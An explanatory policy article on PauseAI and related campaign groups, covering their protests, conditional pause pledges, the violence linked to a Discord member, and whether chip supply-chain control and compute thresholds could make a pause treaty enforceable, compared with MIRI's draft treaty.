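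PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on the harms of existing AI products, and other grassroots organisations. Transformer's reporter also estimated about 300 marchers at the peak, and met people worried about data centres, water use and picture-book illustration as well as extinction. PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought roughly equal numbers, so a politician who assumed that everyone there supported a pause would have overestimated its support. The coalition made the march bigger, and probably more newsworthy, but made its message less clear.

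PauseAI UK's larger march in November went to Downing Street instead of company offices. This fits the idea that protesting at company offices is most useful to a small movement. A few dozen people can get news coverage by protesting outside a famous company, while a crowd of a thousand is big enough to interest a government.

In San Francisco, another group, Stop the AI Race, has asked companies for a more specific promise. The group, whose organisers include Michaël Trazzi, wants the chief executive of every major AI company to commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. This conditional pause avoids the main problem with asking one company to stop.

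Suppose A and B in the race table are companies, and each can promise to pause if the other does. If both promise and keep their word, each gets 3. If either refuses, both race and get 1. So promising never leaves a company worse off than refusing, while pausing alone could leave it with 0. In 2023, Max Tegmark made a similar argument for public pressure on the whole sector. He thought well-meaning executives could pause together, but that none could resist their shareholders alone.

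However, a company could promise to stop and then keep training in secret. If nobody notices, it gets 4. If its rival notices in time and starts racing again, the cheat gets 1. With a probability *q* of being caught, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average, so keeping the promise is better only if *q* is above one third. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9*q*, and *q* has to be above 78%. The rival also has to find out before the cheat has won, because after that there is little point in racing again.

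Trazzi has said that once everyone agrees to a conditional pause, "we can enforce this", according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’*. But he does not seem to have any way to enforce it, and a chief executive could sign believing that at least one lab in the world will always refuse. The promise would be more useful as groundwork for a treaty, because companies that had publicly agreed to stop together would find it awkward to lobby against a law requiring them to do so.

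The Anthropic Institute, a research body within Anthropic, has come fairly close to making the promise. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, by the novelist Robin Sloan (2026), quotes the institute as writing that it expects Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That is a prediction rather than a commitment, and it depends on verification systems that do not exist yet. But requiring verification is reasonable, given how much depends on catching cheats.

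### Who protested at Anthropic?

Anthropic has faced several protests, but PauseAI does not appear to have organised the main ones. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race organised a march of nearly 200 people from Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to OpenAI and xAI. Futurism listed members of PauseAI among the participants but did not specify whether they belonged to PauseAI US. On 11 July, a crowd in the low hundreds marched from OpenAI to Anthropic, again with Stop the AI Race. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of a different group, Stop AI, had earlier held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic.

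PauseAI's own list of protests up to February 2024 includes protests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. The later milestones on PauseAI's website don't include one at Anthropic either. A smaller protest there, particularly one by PauseAI US, could be missing from both lists.

A precise demand can draw people to a march, but it is easily lost in press coverage. Sloan joined because the demand was clear and companies could conceivably meet it, and he wrote that he would have stayed away from a general march against AI. Futurism described the March protest as a call for "a complete stop to AI development" and left out the condition.

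### Could protests put people off?

Some people who share PauseAI's worries think that protests alienate the public and the staff of AI companies. The best-known evidence comes from *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. In six experiments, they presented participants with protests with more or less extreme tactics, then measured support for the movement. They defined extreme tactics as those people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The movements included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigns.

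Participants supported movements less when the tactics were more extreme. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself, largely regardless of their previous views. The researchers attribute this to people seeing the extreme actions as immoral, feeling less connected to the protesters and so identifying less with the movement. This creates a dilemma for activists because, according to earlier research, the same actions can raise awareness and put pressure on institutions.

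PauseAI's protests are much milder than that. Holding placards on a pavement or staging a mock trial harms nobody, though the February march briefly stopped traffic on a main road. The experiments compare one kind of protest with another, so they support PauseAI's decision to stay within the law more than they support the case against protesting. They also tested reactions among the public rather than company staff. An engineer who worries about AI might welcome a respectful conversation at the door but resent a placard telling them to quit.

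A bigger risk for PauseAI is that people will confuse it with more radical groups. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had "kicked out" Reichstadter and Kirchner, who wanted to break the law as civil disobedience. They founded Stop AI in 2024. The two groups have similar names and oppose the same companies, so someone put off by one may well blame the other.

This became a serious problem on 10 April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 20-year-old suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server, an online chat forum, two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack. Elmore said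 that PauseAI explicitly prohibits violence and that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even without any call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating campaigns for regulation with violent movements, and thought that ignoring people's concerns could itself fuel resentment. Thirty-four messages are not much evidence that PauseAI influenced the suspect, but Weiss-Blatt's worry still applies, because the group's warnings about extinction also reach people who aren't volunteers and aren't bound by its ban on violence.

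## Could control of AI chips make a pause enforceable?

A country that secretly broke a pause treaty would gain a lead over those that kept it, so the treaty would work only if inspectors were likely to catch cheats. PauseAI thinks inspectors probably would catch them, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few firms can make.

### What the treaty would forbid

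The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal asks all UN members to sign a treaty creating an AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve each new model before its release. It would also have to approve training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

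- it has more than 10¹² parameters
- its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4

If nobody ever finds a way to make such systems safe, the ban would be permanent. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

PauseAI has revised its proposal at least twice. In February 2025, it replaced its comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It also asked for a faster way of making treaties that no single country could veto. According to quotations from PauseAI's text, the version dated April 2026 would let a large enough coalition of countries veto both the release of a superhuman system, even a safe one, and the values its developers gave it.

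GPT-4 would probably exceed the compute limit. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts GPT-4's training hardware at 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Frontier models now use several times more, so the limit would stop companies from training their successors. It would not withdraw models already in use, and the 2024 and 2025 versions do not make clear whether a company could keep training a model it already had.

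The three tests also give conflicting results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has far fewer than 10¹² parameters and took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but it scored about 90% on MMLU in OpenAI's own tests. Only the exam score would rule it out, and that score isn't available before training starts, when an inspector needs an answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. The paper, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, contains a full draft treaty that limits compute because it is easier to define and measure.

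Controlling the chip supply would not reveal violations of the approval rule if the threshold were one billion parameters. By common rules of thumb, training a model of that size takes about 10²⁰ operations, which a single modern AI chip can do in a few days. PauseAI gives this threshold only as an example, and it should probably drop it.

### From Zeiss mirrors to Nvidia chips

The most advanced chips have features so small that manufacturers print them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the printing machines work in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and PauseAI thinks Zeiss is probably the only company that can. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines, which cost about $200 million each.

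TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to print the processors. It makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to avoid slowing the processors down. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for this memory. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the finished chips.

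Nvidia is the weakest of these chokepoints. PauseAI writes that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, but Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put TPU shipments at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. If Nvidia stopped, Google could carry on. But Google's chips also depend on advanced fabrication and high-bandwidth memory, so a halt at TSMC or ASML would affect both companies.

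### Counting and finding the chips

Control of these stages would let inspectors count the processors leaving TSMC's plants, follow them through packaging and assembly, and check their serial numbers against those that data centres declare. Any mismatch would mean that chips had gone missing. AI chips are also easy to distinguish from phone chips, because they have much more high-bandwidth memory. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* compares tracking chips to tracking the materials for nuclear weapons. However, uranium is radioactive and enriching it leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, while a switched-off chip emits nothing they could detect.

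PauseAI takes its list of ten verification methods from an earlier paper on AI agreements. Inspectors could look for data centres remotely by studying satellite and infrared images or checking for unusual power consumption, though an owner could hide one underground or next to a factory that uses a lot of electricity. Customs and bank records would show chip purchases, but not chips a country makes for itself. Inspectors could visit data centres, chip plants and AI developers if the host country let them in. Whistleblowers might reveal what the other methods missed.

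The last two methods rely on the chips themselves. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from trusted servers, because the delay in its replies limits how far away it can be. Firmware could also make a chip stop working after a set amount of use unless its owner had a licence. PauseAI thinks this could be ready within a year, but Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that can withstand a determined government to take two to five years. Until then, they want inspectors on site, since an owner whose location nobody knows can refuse to install the firmware.

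Records of chips leaving the factory would also omit every chip sold before the treaty. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

### How many chips would a cheat need?

An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Finishing a training run of 10²⁵ operations in that time therefore takes about 2,900 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ takes about 29,000. Inspectors would probably find the larger cluster but might miss the smaller one.

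As algorithms improve, someone secretly breaking a pause needs fewer chips to get the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that training becomes about six times more efficient each year, while Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three times. At the faster rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under PauseAI's limit in about 1.3 years. The table shows how the compute needed for that result would continue to fall.

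| Chips needed for 100 days | At 6× a year | At 3× a year | Could inspectors find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | today | today | probably |
| 2,900 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | uncertain |
| 290 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | doubtful |
| 29 | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | very hard |

The lower rows may be too pessimistic. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so someone with 29 chips would not get the full benefit of progress made with 29,000. Even at the slower rate, a pause that relied on finding chips would become much harder to enforce within about five years.

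The first row may also already be out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with considerably less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI's limit is the same number, but Anthropic proposes it as a threshold for oversight rather than a ban.

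The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest, and guessed that one of those had taken about 3 × 10²⁶. The important number is how much compute a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. But the disclosure makes a secret project look easier than many people had assumed.

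AI companies are considering a different measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Such a limit would account for improvements in algorithms. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Inspectors also cannot measure loss from outside a data centre, so it could not help them find a hidden one.

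### Could ASML stop the industry?

PauseAI also describes "a unilateral supply-chain pause", which would not need a treaty. It claims that if ASML, TSMC or Nvidia stopped, the entire AI industry would stop too. A supplier can hold back all its customers at once, so none of them has to trust the others.

On 13 December 2025, about 25 people protested in Amsterdam to demand that the Dutch government and ASML use this power. PauseAI had announced the protest in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, arguing that "without ASML, the chip supply chain stalls". According to PauseAI, the protesters wanted the government to require ASML to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept checks by an independent commission and demand the same of their own business customers. ASML would impose these terms on TSMC, which would impose them on Nvidia, and so on down to the AI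 companies.

No such moratorium or commission exists yet, and until they did, the demand taken literally would cut off almost every maker of advanced chips, including those for phones and laptops. ASML would also have to know a lot about its customers' customers. Four days before the protest, a Dutch television programme reported that at least one ASML customer had links to the Chinese military (Yang and Chen, *ASML faces scrutiny after report ties customers to China's military suppliers*).

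The Dutch government already requires permits for exports of EUV machines, so it could legally do more. But it has used its controls to influence which countries lead in AI, and has shown little interest in slowing AI development everywhere. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinate their AI supply chains (Sterling 2026, *Netherlands to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite ASML dispute*). It has also protested against a proposed American law that would stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to China (PulseAugur, *Netherlands protests US bid to expand ASML chip equipment sales ban*).

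Even if the government agreed and TSMC could get no new machines, the company would go on printing chips with the ones it has. PauseAI points out that ASML can shut these machines down remotely, a feature intended mostly for an invasion of Taiwan. Doing so would halt production much faster, but the chips already in data centres would keep running.

By a rough calculation, a complete halt in chip production would slow AI progress by about a third on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5 times a year. If algorithms also improve sixfold a year, what the industry can do grows 15 times a year, and halting chip production would leave the sixfold improvement. Leading developers could also rent or buy chips from others, since Epoch AI estimates that they probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

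This probably understates the long-run effect. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage would also slow the sixfold improvement, and AI chips typically last only a few years. A supply stop would therefore slow AI development more and more over time. It would not be a pause, but it could be very useful alongside a treaty.

### Chinese chips, smuggling and scattered training

China would also keep making its own chips if the West cut off supply. Export controls bar the Chinese manufacturer SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it uses older ones and exposes each layer several times. PauseAI estimates that SMIC's AI chips are about three years behind TSMC's and notes that many are faulty. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project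 thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

But China could break a pause without catching up with TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 very likely has the computing power of at least 414,000 H100s. If so, the Huawei site has the power of at least 29,000 H100s, the number in the calculation above, and could in theory complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

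PauseAI underestimates this problem. Its feasibility page argues that banning frontier training in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough for a time because China seems "pretty far behind". Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

Inspectors would also have to find smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate is almost 50 times the number needed for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. These chips got past American export controls, which have no inspectors inside China. A treaty that China had signed could work better, but the chips already smuggled in would be unaccounted for when it took effect.

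Someone violating a pause could also spread training across many small sites. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents, using roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of PauseAI's limit, and slow connections between sites make larger runs harder. But if this kind of training improves, finding large data centres will no longer be enough to enforce a pause.

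### Restricting research, and MIRI's stricter draft

PauseAI would consider limits on publishing and hardware for a time when people could train a dangerous model on consumer hardware. The hardware limits could cover chip design, lithography and new kinds of machine such as quantum computers. PauseAI defends the limits on publishing by arguing that governments already ban some information, such as child sexual abuse material, and that biosecurity researchers have limited the publication of dangerous work.

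The comparison with illegal images is poor, because police can recognise those on sight. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was mostly about machine translation, so a censor would have had to foresee what it would lead to. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. A ban on publication also would not affect discoveries that companies keep secret, and it would make it harder for outside researchers to find flaws in AI systems. Limits on hardware would burden everyone who uses a computer, including scientists with no connection to AI.

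The MIRI draft goes further and bans the research itself, along with any work that would make the treaty harder to verify. The draft says inspectors could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview these people, encourage whistleblowers, and check that medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list.

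| | PauseAI's proposal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Banned training | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or the capability limit, unless safe | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exemptions |
| Training that needs approval | Above, for example, one billion parameters | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Unclear | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips under monitoring | No stated minimum | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
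| Research | Possible limits on publication | Bans on work towards superintelligence |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and start monitoring it, and owners could keep using their chips for permitted work such as running existing models. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in person. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two countries would also run the treaty's council by unanimous agreement, whereas PauseAI wants a process that no single country can block.

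The small size of these clusters closes much of the gap that PauseAI's limit leaves open. At the fast but realistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred hidden clusters of that size could reach it in a week if they worked together perfectly, so the draft also bans linking them.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think racing is worse. In November 2025, they wrote that the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, though progress in AI could weaken it. If algorithms have since become three to six times more efficient, the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to drop to between three and five to remain equally strict.
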